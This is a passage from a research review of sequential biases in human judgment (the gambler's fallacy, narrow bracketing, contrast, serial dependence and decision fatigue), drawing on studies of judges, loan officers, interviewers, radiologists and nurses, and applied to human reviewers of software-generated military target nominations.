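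These gaps do not directly give the number of decisions that the bias changed. Let *a* be the usual share of favourable decisions and *b* the gap. After a favourable decision, the chance of another falls below *a* by *b*(1 − *a*). After an unfavourable one, it rises above *a* by *ba*. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the share of decisions that would have gone the other way without the bias:

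R = a · b(1 − a) + (1 − a) · ba = 2ba(1 − a)

| Decisions | Gap after a favourable decision | Share of decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum, all cases | 0.5 points | 0.2% |
| Asylum, similar cases on the same day, extreme judges left out | 3.3 points | 1.6% |
| Loans, flat pay | 8 points | 2.6% |
| Loans, flat pay, moderate officers | 23 points | 9% |
| Consecutive pitches | 1.5 points | 0.6% |

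The first and last percentages were calculated from the formula, and the other three are the researchers' own. The officers on flat pay were right only 66 percent of the time, so some of their changed decisions replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The researchers' formula for the net increase in mistakes gives about 0.7 percentage points for these officers.

### When the effect grows

Two identical decisions in a row usually had a stronger effect than one. Asylum judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant a request after two grants than after two denials, a difference of about a fifth of the average grant rate. They were 3.7 points less likely to grant one after a denial followed by a grant than after two denials. Loan officers, across all pay schemes, were 7.5 points less likely to approve a loan after two approvals than after two rejections. Umpires judging consecutive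 pitches were 2.1 points less likely to call a strike after two called strikes than after two called balls.

The effect was also stronger when consecutive cases were similar. Granting asylum to one applicant lowered the next applicant's chances by about 6 points if the two had the same nationality and by about 2 points if they did not.

The tendency to avoid repeating decisions weakened with experience. The gap was 4.8 points for asylum judges with less than eight years on the job and 1.6 points for the rest. Chen and colleagues also found the difference when they compared the same judges earlier and later in their careers, so the departure of more biased judges doesn't fully explain it.

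Among baseball umpires, the effect depended heavily on how clear the evidence was. When a pitch was within an inch and a half of the edge of the strike zone, umpires were 3.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike. For obvious pitches, the difference was 0.2 points.

Loan officers who spent longer on a file were less affected by the previous one. The fitted relationship implies a gap of about 13 points at one minute and none at around four and a half minutes. But the officers chose how long to spend, and those who took longer may have been more careful in other ways.

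A reviewer with 20 seconds for each nomination, whose superiors want more targets, would face several of the conditions associated with a larger effect: little time, little evidence and a reward for approving regardless of accuracy. But loan officers saw only six files in a session and asylum judges about two cases a day, so we can't tell from either group what happens after 30 decisions in a row.

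### The gambler's fallacy

Chen and colleagues favor the *gambler's fallacy* as an explanation. This is the belief that a random event becomes less likely when it has just happened. Someone who has seen a fair coin land on heads three times in a row may feel that tails is due, although the chance is still one half. People expect even a short sequence to look like the long-run average, so they find streaks suspicious. A judge who thinks this way and has just seen a strong case expects the next one to be weak, even before opening the file.

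The researchers adapt a model by the economist Matthew Rabin. The decision-maker imagines that cases are drawn from a small urn and not put back, so each strong case leaves fewer strong ones for later. A full urn replaces the old one after every third case. With ten nominations in the urn, the reviewer's expectation that the next one is valid changes as follows.

| Decisions so far | Five in ten valid | Nine in ten valid |
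|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% |
| One approval | 44% | 89% |
| Two approvals | 38% | 88% |
| One rejection | 56% | 100% |

The correct expectation stays at 50 or 90 percent throughout. The reviewer combines their own expectation with the evidence in the file. Strong evidence outweighs a false expectation, which would explain why umpires hardly ever change their calls on obvious pitches. So experienced judges may believe in the fallacy as much as beginners do but rely more on the evidence in the case.

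Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- *Quotas.* Someone who wants to grant only a certain number of requests becomes stricter after granting several. But then only the number of recent grants should matter, and for judges and umpires the order mattered too. The loan officers did not show this. None of the three groups had an official quota.
- *Learning.* People may still be working out how strict to be. This fits poorly with judges who have years of experience, and with umpires, whose rulebook defines the zone.
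- *Fairness.* An umpire may make up for a harsh call by favouring the same team on the next pitch. The effect should then be strongest after mistakes, but it was 0.7 points after wrong calls and 1.8 after correct ones.
- *Appearances.* A decision-maker may avoid streaks because other people find them suspicious. The loan officers had no such reason, because the experimenters never reported the order of their decisions to anyone.

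People may avoid repeating a decision because, before seeing the next case, they expect a weak one to follow a strong one. There could also be a contrast effect, in which a case looks weaker once they see it because the one before it was strong. Both explanations predict the same sequence of decisions, so a record of decisions cannot distinguish between them.

Psychologists have recently argued over the gambler's fallacy. In *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025) showed 750 people sequences of coloured balls. Participants who named the next colour committed the fallacy. Those who gave a probability for a truly random sequence did not reliably do so, which suggests that people may not hold the false belief that the model assumes.

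van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results from the same data but disagreed with this conclusion. When they looked only at how people reacted to the last ball, they found the fallacy in the probabilities as well, and it grew with the length of the streak. A separate reanalysis, *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, also argues that the fallacy appears in probability judgments.

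Both sides of the dispute find the fallacy when people have to name a colour, and approving or rejecting a nomination is more like naming a colour than giving a probability. The dispute therefore matters less for whether reviewers are likely to show the fallacy than for how to correct it. If the false belief is real, explaining to reviewers how random sequences behave might help. If people alternate only when they have to give one of two answers, asking them for a probability first might work better.

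### Balancing the day's decisions

People may also try to balance their decisions over a whole day. *Narrow bracketing* means judging a case against a small set, such as that day's cases, when it should be judged against all cases. An admissions interviewer who has praised three applicants today may hesitate to praise a fourth, even though the school will compare that applicant with hundreds of others.

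In *Daily Horizons*, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) looked for this tendency in 9,323 interviews that 31 interviewers conducted for an American business school. The interviewers saw an average of 4.5 applicants a day and gave each an overall score from 1 to 5. When an interviewer's average score earlier in the day was 0.75 points higher (one standard deviation), the next applicant's score was about 0.075 points lower.

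This effect is small on a five-point scale, but an applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard admissions test, or nearly two more years of work experience to offset it. Simonsohn and Gino could estimate the effect separately for 18 interviewers, and it went in the expected direction for 17 of them.

The effect grew as the day went on, as it would if interviewers wanted the day to end with a normal mix of scores. Stronger applicants did not tend to come before weaker ones, judging by test scores and work experience. The effect was also weak or absent in the separate scores for qualities such as communication and teamwork. Simonsohn and Gino take this as evidence against a contrast effect, which should make an inarticulate applicant look especially bad straight after an eloquent one. Interviewers would have less reason to keep a daily balance for each quality.

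Under narrow bracketing, the day's total matters regardless of order, so two high scores in the morning should weigh as much as two just now. Under the gambler's fallacy, the most recent decisions matter most, and the end of the day has no special importance. The asylum data fit the gambler's fallacy somewhat better, because the latest decision mattered even when the number of recent grants was the same. The effect also seemed to carry over from one day to the next at about half the size, though the difference between same-day and next-day cases was not statistically significant. But the two explanations overlap, and Simonsohn and Gino themselves suggest that interviewers may feel a weaker applicant is due after several good ones.

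The interview study is also uncertain because Simonsohn received the data through Gino, who was later accused of manipulating data in other work and has denied it. Simonsohn (2023) says he found no sign of tampering and did not plan to retract the paper. All but one of the files had identical creation and last-editing times, and online searches confirmed that many of the listed applicants had attended the school. But the school no longer has the original records, and he describes his check as partial. He considers faking the result difficult but "far from impossible". Until someone repeats the study with other data, readers can be more confident in the general idea than in the exact numbers.

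### A queue with nine valid nominations in ten

In a queue where nine nominations in ten are valid, long runs of approvals are normal. The chance that the next 20 nominations are all valid is about 12 percent, even if invalid ones occur at random. A reviewer who underestimates how common such runs are will feel after a while that a rejection is due and may reject a valid nomination over a minor flaw, which works against drift toward approval.

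The reviewer may do more harm just after a correct rejection. In the urn example, one rejection uses up the only invalid nomination, so the reviewer is certain that the next one will be valid. If it is also invalid, it gets less scrutiny than it would anywhere else in the queue.

Suppose a reviewer of 1,000 nominations would, without this bias, approve all 900 valid ones and reject all 100 invalid ones. About ten of the invalid nominations come straight after a rejection. By the formula, a reviewer with the 8-point gap of the loan officers on flat pay would approve seven of those ten and reject about seven valid nominations elsewhere in the queue. The reviewer would still reject 100 in total, so the approval rate would stay at 90 percent. With the 3.3-point gap from the asylum courts, the reviewer would approve three invalid nominations.

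These figures are probably too high for a reviewer who approves nine in ten. Chen and colleagues found almost no effect among asylum judges with extreme grant rates, and the urn model also predicts a weaker effect when one answer is much more common. The closest match is the loan officers on flat pay, who approved 81 percent of loans, but those with moderate approval rates showed a much larger effect than the group as a whole.

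Narrow bracketing would have a similar result over a whole day. A reviewer who handles 36 nominations a day would see three or four invalid ones on average, but chance alone would produce seven or more on about one day in 16. On such a day, a reviewer who has rejected five by noon may start to wonder whether they are being too strict instead of doubting the nominations. On a day with no invalid nominations, the same reviewer may look for something to reject before the shift ends.

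Neither bias reliably limits drift, because both pull reviewers toward the share of rejections they expect. A reviewer who comes to believe that the software is almost never wrong will no longer feel that a rejection is due. Very long runs might encourage that belief. Dorst (2024), in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, argues that sensible people with limited data and memory would expect a change after a short streak but a continuation after a long one. In an early draft of their study, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014) note that people are more likely to expect a streak to continue when they are unsure of the underlying rate. They found no strong sign of this in their three settings, but a reviewer who does not know how often the software is wrong has the same uncertainty.

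Software errors may also come in clusters, which would make the bias more harmful. If an outdated map or a reassigned phone number leads to several invalid nominations, they may arrive close together and look alike. The first rejection should then make the reviewer more suspicious of the next nomination. The asylum judges did the opposite, most strongly when consecutive cases were similar.

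## Does one case change how the next one looks?

Besides changing what a reviewer expects, the preceding case may change how the next file looks once it is open. In a *contrast effect*, people judge a case weaker after a strong one, or stronger after a weak one. In *assimilation*, the opposite effect, they judge a case to be more like the preceding one than it is.

Both fit into one equation. Let q(t) be the quality of the current case and q(t−1) the quality of the case before it, each measured from the average case, so that an average case scores zero. The reviewer's judgment J(t) is then

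J(t) = a · q(t) + b · q(t−1) + error

A reviewer who judges every case on its own merits has b = 0. A strong preceding case lowers the next judgment if b is negative (contrast) and raises it if b is positive (assimilation). If half the reviewers in a group show contrast and half show assimilation, the effects can cancel out, leaving an average b near zero even though the order of cases affects every reviewer.

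To estimate b, a researcher needs a measure of each case's quality that does not come from the reviewer.

### Job interviews and earnings news

*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) studies two selection processes in Germany, one that awards a prestigious grant to university students and one that hires staff and interns for a large consulting company. The organisers assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots more or less at random, and interviewers had no quota. Two other people assessed each candidate independently, and the researchers used their ratings to measure candidate quality.

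| | Study grant | Consulting company |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews in the data | 29,466 | 8,423 |
| Interviews per interviewer | 12 over two days | usually 3 in a day |
| Average share of yes votes | 37% | 31% |
| Change in the chance of a yes vote if the preceding candidate got one | −6 points | −13 points |
| Average share of candidates who succeeded | 25% | 29% |
| Change in the chance of success for each preceding candidate with a yes vote | −4 points | −7 points |

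In the grant interviews, following a better candidate hurt about a quarter as much as being worse by the same amount. If a is set to 1, b is about −0.25 for the grant interviews and about −0.45 for the consulting company. The other candidates in a grant interviewer's group also mattered, even those who came later, because interviewers could adjust their ratings at the end. But the candidate just before had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate.

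These data include the quality of candidates as well as the decisions on them, so they can help separate contrast from the gambler's fallacy. The quality of the preceding candidate still mattered when Radbruch and Schiprowski controlled for the vote on that candidate. Two yes votes in a row had no more effect than one, whereas under the gambler's fallacy they should have more.

The consulting company also scored cognitive skills separately from skills such as leadership and teamwork. A preceding candidate with strong cognitive skills lowered the next candidate's cognitive score nearly three times as much as one equally strong in the other skills. An interviewer who expected a weaker candidate would have no reason to make this distinction. The scores for leadership and teamwork showed a similar pattern, but the difference there could be due to chance. By contrast, Simonsohn and Gino had found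 little or no effect in the separate scores of business-school interviewers.

Stock markets offer another way to separate expectation from perception. In *A Tough Act to Follow*, Hartzmark and Shue (2018) studied how investors respond to companies' earnings announcements. Investors found today's news less impressive if yesterday's announcements had been surprisingly good, and more impressive if they had been surprisingly bad. If good news yesterday had led investors to expect bad news today, they could have sold before today's announcement. Hartzmark and Shue conclude that investors misperceived the news when it came, rather than expecting the wrong thing beforehand.

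Radbruch and Schiprowski also cite earlier field evidence of contrast from speed dating, where people are less likely to say yes to someone after meeting an attractive partner. Grant interviewers, investors and people looking for a date have little in common, so contrast is unlikely to be specific to one profession.

### Medical images and gymnastics scores

In judgments of images, b usually has the opposite sign. People see an image as more similar to the one before than it really is, an effect that vision psychologists call *serial dependence*. Fischer and Whitney were among the first to describe it, in experiments on the orientation of simple patterns. Cicchini, Mikellidou and Burr (2024), in *Serial Dependence in Perception*, review the evidence and conclude that the effect occurs in nearly every aspect of perception and is strongest when the image is weak or ambiguous. They consider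 it useful on the whole because the world rarely changes much from one moment to the next, but a queue of unrelated images lacks that stability.

Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, recruited radiologists at a conference in Chicago, 13 of whom completed the experiment:

1. A blurred grey shape, standing in for a tumour, appeared on part of a real mammogram for half a second.
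2. Visual noise replaced it.
3. The radiologist adjusted a second shape until it matched the remembered one, which took about three seconds.
4. The next shape followed, up to a total of 255.

The shapes came from a set of 147 that changed gradually from one into the next, so the researchers could measure the direction and size of every error. When two consecutive shapes were fairly similar, the radiologists' answers moved about 13 percent of the way toward the preceding shape. In terms of the equation, with q as a position in the set of shapes instead of a measure of quality,

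J(t) = q(t) + 0.13 · [q(t−1) − q(t)] = 0.87 · q(t) + 0.13 · q(t−1)

so b is about +0.13. Eleven students without medical training showed nearly the same pull, which suggests that expertise gives little protection.

The participants were judging artificial shapes, however, not making diagnoses, and Manassi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tested whether the effect persists in a real reading room. Two later experiments were more realistic in different ways. In one, *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram*, Ren, Canas-Bajo and colleagues (2023) replaced the grey shapes with realistic computer-generated mammograms and found that judgments were pulled toward the previous one or two images, though the 80 participants were not medical experts.

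Ren, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments*, analysed about 756,000 answers from 1,137 users of an app, mostly medical students. The users classified real photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and learned after each answer whether they were right. The researchers ranked the lesions by how many users considered them malignant. When a lesion was moderately similar to the preceding one on this scale, users did worse than the researchers estimated they would have done without the preceding lesion's influence. Sensitivity (d′) fell by up to 0.20, from an overall value of 1.46, and the error rate rose by up to 4.1 percentage points. The effect was smaller when the two lesions were nearly identical or very different.

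This evidence is less direct than that from the radiologists' experiment with shapes, because the researchers inferred the pull from a loss of accuracy. The reported overall error rate of 18.6 percent also fits poorly with their other figures, which imply about 24 percent if every answer counts equally. But this experiment is the closest of the group to checking images in a queue, because it had a large sample, real photographs and two possible answers.

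Assimilation may extend beyond quick visual judgments. In *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006) examined gymnastics scores and argued that judges may score a performance closer to the one before it. A gymnast would then benefit from following a strong competitor, whereas candidates for the German study grant did better after a weak one.

### What decides the direction?

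Mussweiler argues in *'Everything is relative'* that people who compare two things look either for similarities or for differences, and tend to find what they look for. Looking for similarities leads to assimilation, and looking for differences leads to contrast. This would explain why interviewers, whose job is to tell candidates apart, show contrast. But nobody can see which kind of comparison a reviewer is making, so the theory can explain either result afterwards.

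Similarity between neighbouring cases is easier to measure, but it does not by itself determine the direction of the effect. Serial dependence requires neighbouring cases to be fairly similar, but contrast in the grant interviews was also stronger between similar candidates. A yes vote for the preceding candidate lowered the current candidate's chance of a yes by about 8 percentage points if the preceding candidate shared more characteristics with the current one, such as gender or field of study, than the candidate before that did. The reduction was about 2 points if the preceding candidate shared fewer.

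The two findings are compatible if "similar" means something different in each study. Radbruch and Schiprowski measured whether candidates were the same kind of person, and found that large differences in quality accounted for the contrast. Manassi and colleagues measured similarity in the feature the radiologists had to judge. Perhaps people contrast cases that are alike in kind but far apart in quality, and assimilate cases that are close in quality. This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it directly.

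Both effects seem to be larger when a case is ambiguous. Serial dependence is strongest for unclear images, and baseball umpires avoided repeating their last call mainly on borderline pitches.

Both effects weaken with time, but on very different scales. The radiologists' judgments were pulled toward shapes they had seen roughly 5 to 10 seconds earlier, with no clear pull from older ones. In the grant interviews, contrast was about half as strong when an hour or more separated two candidates, and close to zero overnight. Intervening cases also mattered, because among earlier candidates interviewed equally long ago, those who came immediately before had more influence than those with another interview in between.

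Timing can also affect whether a judgment shifts toward the previous item or away from it. In *Serial dependence is absent at the time of perception*, Bliss, Sun and D'Esposito (2017) varied how long people had to remember something before reporting its location. Immediate reports showed no attraction toward the previous location and some sign of a shift away from it. Attraction appeared as the delay grew and was strongest at six seconds. Looking at an image for longer may also reverse the effect. Manassi and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had been looking at images of fatty breast tissue judged the next image to be denser than it was.

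Whether people give a rating or a yes-or-no answer does not seem to determine whether they show contrast or assimilation. The grant interviewers showed contrast in both their ratings and their votes, while assimilation appeared in both the radiologists' adjustable shapes and the app users' two-way choices. Whether people had to judge the preceding case might matter more. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a British study in which people looked at a face without rating it and then rated the next one. Their ratings showed contrast, whereas experiments that ask for a rating of every face often find assimilation. But the German interviewers rated every candidate and still showed contrast, so this is not a general rule.

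Other experiments suggest that people are drawn more toward their previous answer than toward what they previously saw. In *Effects of perceptual and decisional uncertainty on serial dependence in orientation perception*, answers shifted by about one degree toward the previous answer, with no detectable shift toward the previous pattern. *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response* reports the same pull toward the previous answer when it and the previous pattern pointed in opposite directions. If this applied to nominations, a reviewer who had wrongly accepted one file would be more likely to accept the next, whereas asylum judges and loan officers tended to be less likely to approve a case after approving the one before.

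Even within a single task, judgments can shift away from the previous item or toward it. Akselberg, Cardona and colleagues (2025), in *Between repulsion and attraction in serial biases*, repeated an experiment by Chen and Bae in which people estimated a direction. They confirmed that the estimates moved away from the previous direction, but moved toward it when participants also had to do a distracting task. *Attractive serial dependence arises during decision-making* reports both biases in one memory task, with the attraction emerging later than the repulsion. Experts have not settled on a definition of the effect, as Manassi, Murai and Whitney (2023) point out in their meta-analysis, *Serial dependence in visual perception*.

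It is therefore fairly certain that neighbouring cases influence each other and that the influence fades. Its direction is much harder to predict for a new kind of work. The best available guess is that b is negative when people judge a whole person or file, and positive when they glance at an unclear image.

### A weak file after a strong one

Suppose a nomination is 12 points weaker than the average file, on some scale of how convincing the evidence is. The reviewer rejects anything more than 10 points below average, so this nomination should just fail. The preceding file is either 40 points above average or 40 points below. With the coefficients from the grant interviews (a = 1, b = −0.25) and from the radiologists (a = 0.87, b = 0.13), the weak file looks like this:

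| Preceding file | No influence | Contrast | Assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong (+40) | −12, reject | −22, reject | −5, **approve** |
| Very weak (−40) | −12, reject | −2, **approve** | −16, reject |

Contrast leads a reviewer to approve a weak file after a very weak one, because it looks good by comparison. With assimilation, the reviewer approves it after a very strong file, because some of that file's strength carries over. The gambler's fallacy predicts the same decisions as contrast in both cases.

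The assimilation column probably exaggerates the effect. Serial dependence weakens or disappears when consecutive cases are very different, as these two files are. If the reviewer spends 20 seconds on each nomination, the previous image may also be too old to bias the next judgement as it did for the radiologists.

None of these experiments used target files, so they cannot show which column applies, and the answer may differ between checks. A reviewer who has just seen a truck might be too quick to see another in a blurred object, because that task resembles the image experiments. Contrast seems more likely when the reviewer decides whether a house still has a military use, which is more like judging a candidate.

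Whether reviewers judge a nomination as more like the previous one (assimilation) or less like it (contrast) matters for safety. In a randomly ordered queue where nine nominations in ten are valid, about 90 percent of the invalid ones come straight after a valid one, and assimilation would make many of these look a little better than they are. Contrast would do most of its harm by making an invalid nomination look better when it follows another invalid one, which happens less often, particularly if the first was blatantly wrong and the second only slightly.

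Contrast also develops differently from fatigue. In the grant interviews it was strongest at the start, at about 10 percentage points for the second and third candidates, and fell to about 3 points for the last three of the twelve. Radbruch and Schiprowski think this is because interviewers had more candidates to compare with by then. Neither experience from earlier rounds of interviews nor interviewer training reduced the effect. If the same applies to target review, a reviewer would be most prone to contrast at the beginning of a batch, before any decline from long searching sets in.

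Telling people about the effect may not be enough. In early 2023 the grant programme began explaining contrast in its briefing for interviewers and advising them on how to counteract it. This did not detectably reduce the effect, and the estimates rule out a reduction of half or more. Radbruch and Schiprowski then simulated an interview order in which consecutive candidates had as little in common as possible. In the simulation, the influence of the preceding vote fell by about 40 percent.

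Separating similar cases could help a target reviewer whether b is positive or negative, because both contrast and serial dependence are weaker between dissimilar neighbours. But it would also make shared errors harder to notice. If one outdated map has produced five invalid nominations, a reviewer is more likely to notice what they have in common when they appear together than when they are scattered across a shift.

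## Does making many decisions wear down judgment?

Tiredness should build up over a shift and ease with rest, whereas the influence of one case on the next fades within seconds in some kinds of work and overnight in others. Researchers, who usually call this tiredness decision fatigue, have reported signs of it among doctors, lenders and financial analysts, but the most careful field test so far, on nurses in Sweden, found almost none.

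### Two theories of tiredness

In the older theory, *ego depletion*, the psychologist Roy Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited inner resource. Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg (2021) explain in *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* that the resource works somewhat like a muscle. Each task that takes self-control tires it, and the person does worse on the next one. Nobody has identified this resource. In the process model, a rival version, hard work shifts people's motivation and attention away from the task instead of draining a resource.

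Economists assume that thinking takes effort and that people put in effort where they expect it to be useful. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, use one such theory, *rational inattention*, to predict how tiredness should affect decisions. In this theory, people stop gathering information when learning a little more isn't worth the effort. The same work takes more effort when they are tired, so they gather less information and rely more on what they believed before they opened the file.

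The economists Matějka and McKay put this into a formula. Let a right decision be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, let λ be the cost of information on that scale, and let p be the share of all nominations that the reviewer approves. Then

P(approve a valid nomination) = p · e^(1/λ) / [p · e^(1/λ) + 1 − p]

P(approve an invalid nomination) = p / [p + (1 − p) · e^(1/λ)]

If a share g of the nominations is valid, and g is at least one half, the best p is

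p = [g · (e^(1/λ) + 1) − 1] / [e^(1/λ) − 1]

or 1, whichever is smaller. For 1,000 nominations of which 900 are valid, a rising cost of information has the following effect.

| Cost of information (λ) | Approved | Invalid among the approved | Valid but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 905 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 930 | 32 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 972 | 74 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

As the penalty for reading a nomination rises toward 0.5, sensitivity falls and the criterion rises. At 0.5, the reviewer approves every nomination unread, because approval is right nine times in ten and the penalty for reading exceeds the benefit.

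The table treats both mistakes as equally bad. A reviewer who considers a wrong approval more than nine times as bad as a wrong rejection would end up rejecting everything unread. Rational inattention therefore predicts a drift toward whichever answer looks best without opening the file. Which answer that is depends on the share of valid nominations and on what the reviewer stands to lose.

The two theories also differ on what would help. In its simple form, ego depletion implies that a reviewer who has made many demanding decisions will do worse on the next one, however important it is, until they rest. Rational inattention implies that a tired reviewer can still examine a file closely given a good reason, and that even a rested one may barely look at it if they think the software is almost always right.

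### What happened when many laboratories tested ego depletion

Published experiments had suggested a depletion effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. Hagger and colleagues (2016) then had 23 laboratories run the same experiment on 2,141 people. Participants watched words on a screen and pressed a key when they saw the letter e. Half had to hold back if another vowel was close by, which takes self-control. Everyone then did a second demanding task. The group that had used more self-control did only 0.04 standard deviations worse, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

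Kathleen Vohs, whose earlier experiments had supported depletion, led a second test with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. Vohs and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.06, which they could not distinguish from zero. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of the size they had expected. When they included the participants their planned rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny.

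These results count against the idea of a resource that a short task can drain. They tell us much less about a full working day, because the tiring task in such experiments takes minutes. They also don't count against rational inattention, which requires only that effort become more burdensome.

### Prescriptions, loans and forecasts

The best-known medical evidence concerns antibiotics for coughs, colds and similar infections, which often do not need them. Linder and colleagues (2014) studied 21,867 visits to 204 clinicians over 16 months, according to The Hospitalist's *Ego depletion in the clinic*. Compared with the first hour of a clinic session, the odds of an antibiotic prescription were 1 percent higher in the second hour, 14 percent higher in the third and 26 percent higher in the fourth. At those odds, a clinician who prescribed antibiotics at 40 percent of visits in the first hour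 would prescribe them at about 46 percent in the fourth. Writing a prescription is easier than explaining to a patient why they don't need one, so the pattern fits fatigue. But the researchers knew only the scheduled time of each visit, so clinicians may have hurried because they were running late rather than because they were tired.

The same pattern did not appear in a much larger set of records from the Israeli army. Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, analysed 2,012,297 visits to 317 doctors. Antibiotic prescriptions for upper respiratory infections went from 9.7 percent at 8 a.m. to 8.8 percent at 4 p.m., with no steady trend. But over the same hours, the share of visits that ended in sick leave fell from 12.4 to 8.0 percent. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3 to 3.0 percent by noon, dipped after lunch and returned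 to 3.0 percent by 4 p.m.

Gutman and colleagues attribute both changes to fatigue, because a tired doctor may prefer whatever saves effort and suits the army. However, their records did not show how ill the soldiers were or how busy the doctors were. A soldier who wakes up too ill to work will probably see a doctor in the morning, which would produce the fall in sick leave even if the doctors were not tired.

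Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, examined 26,501 credit applications at a major bank. Credit officers approved fewer applications around midday than early or late in the day. The researchers regard rejection as the officers' easy option, and estimate that the bank would have collected $509,023 more in one month if officers had approved applications at the early-morning rate all day. The afternoon recovery is more consistent with a benefit from lunch than with a steady build-up of tiredness.

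Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019) directly examined the number of decisions made by financial analysts, who often forecast the earnings of several companies in one day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* puts the sample at 386,924 forecasts. The more forecasts an analyst had issued that day, the less accurate the next one was. Analysts also took more shortcuts, such as giving a round number, repeating their own earlier forecast or staying close to what other analysts had predicted. Because earnings eventually become public, the researchers could measure errors, which was not possible in most of the medical studies. But analysts can usually choose which company to start with, and they may leave the ones they care least about until last.

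Persson and colleagues reported in 2019 that surgeons at a Swedish orthopaedic clinic scheduled an operation for about 40 percent of the first patients they saw in a half-day shift, but only about 20 percent of the last. Researchers have thus interpreted more antibiotics, fewer operations, fewer loans and less sick leave all as signs of the same tiredness. Andersson and colleagues object that researchers in this field seldom know beforehand which way fatigue should push a decision, but can easily explain either direction afterwards.

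### The Swedish nurses

Andersson and colleagues set out to remove that freedom with a *registered report*, in which a journal accepts the plan for a study before the researchers see the data. Two of the four researchers, Persson and Tinghög, had also worked on the surgeon study, so they had no obvious interest in finding no effect. The team first explored 203,100 decisions from an earlier period and fixed their hypotheses and rules. They got access to the new data, 231,076 calls to 174 nurses from the autumns of 2021 and 2022, only after the journal accepted the plan in May 2024.

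The nurses worked for 1177, a national telephone service that gives medical advice. They rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone in person, from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately). In a typical shift of six to eight hours, a nurse took 21 calls, with a median length of 6.6 minutes and about five minutes between them. Calls reached the nurses on duty in a nearly random order, so they could not save the easy ones for later.

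The researchers made two comparisons:

- **Morning and afternoon shifts.** Between 1 and 5 p.m., nurses near the end of a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken 25.6 calls, against 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for the afternoon nurses. Both groups drew their calls from the same pool at the same time of day.
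- **Before and after a break.** In busy stretches, with at most five minutes between calls, the researchers compared the five calls before a break of 8 to 40 minutes with the five calls after it.

The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their usual answer, defined as the rating that a nurse gave most often for that type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, because sending a caller to a doctor is safer than ruling out a serious illness and takes less questioning.

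| Comparison | Outcome | Effect of more fatigue | 95% interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End against start of shift | Usual answer (odds ratio) | 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
| End against start of shift | Urgency (standard deviations) | 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.10 | 22 |
| Before against after a break | Usual answer (odds ratio) | 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Before against after a break | Urgency (standard deviations) | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 | 48 |

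An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if fatigue has no effect than if it has an effect in the predicted direction. Andersson and colleagues had set 10 as the threshold for conclusive evidence, and all four results passed it. Before the break, when the nurses should have been more tired, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

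The Bayes factors look more decisive than they are, because they depend on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis allows for. For urgency at the end of a shift, the researchers used a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, although the ratings only run from 0 to 4. With a range that wide, a small effect counts as evidence for no effect. With a standard deviation of 0.28 points, which matches the effect size they had planned for, the factor of 22 against fatigue becomes roughly 1.4 in its favour, which is hardly evidence either way. On the same basis, the other three results still favour no effect, by factors of about 2 to 15.

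The intervals are a better guide. Andersson and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect half as large as the one among the surgeons, and the highest values in the intervals are only about a quarter of the surgeons' effect. A large effect on the nurses' ratings is therefore very unlikely, but a small one at the end of a shift remains possible.

Nurses in the study gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3 percent at around 6 p.m. and 21.1 percent at around midnight. The increase is more likely to reflect different people calling in the evening, when ordinary clinics are closed, but someone looking only at these figures could easily attribute it to decision fatigue.

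Andersson and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They tested one theory of fatigue in one organisation, where software guided the nurses through each caller's symptoms. They did not ask the nurses how tired they felt, and they had to infer shifts and breaks from gaps between calls, so the nurses may have spent some "breaks" doing paperwork.

More importantly for a reviewer of target nominations, the researchers had no right answer for each call, so they could test whether ratings shifted but not whether nurses made more mistakes. A tired nurse who rates some callers too high and others too low could leave the average unchanged, although such errors would probably have made the usual answer less frequent.

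### Why a review of 82 studies sounds more positive

Five months after the Swedish study, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) published *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, which covered 82 studies, 72 of them quantitative. They found clear evidence of decision fatigue in 45 percent of the quantitative tests for it.

If fatigue had no effect and every test were sound, only a few percent of tests should show a significant effect in the expected direction. Real fatigue could explain the 45 percent share, but so could differences between morning and afternoon patients, researchers trying several analyses, and journals preferring positive results. Maier and colleagues counted results instead of combining them into one estimate, so the 45 percent does not measure the size of the effect.

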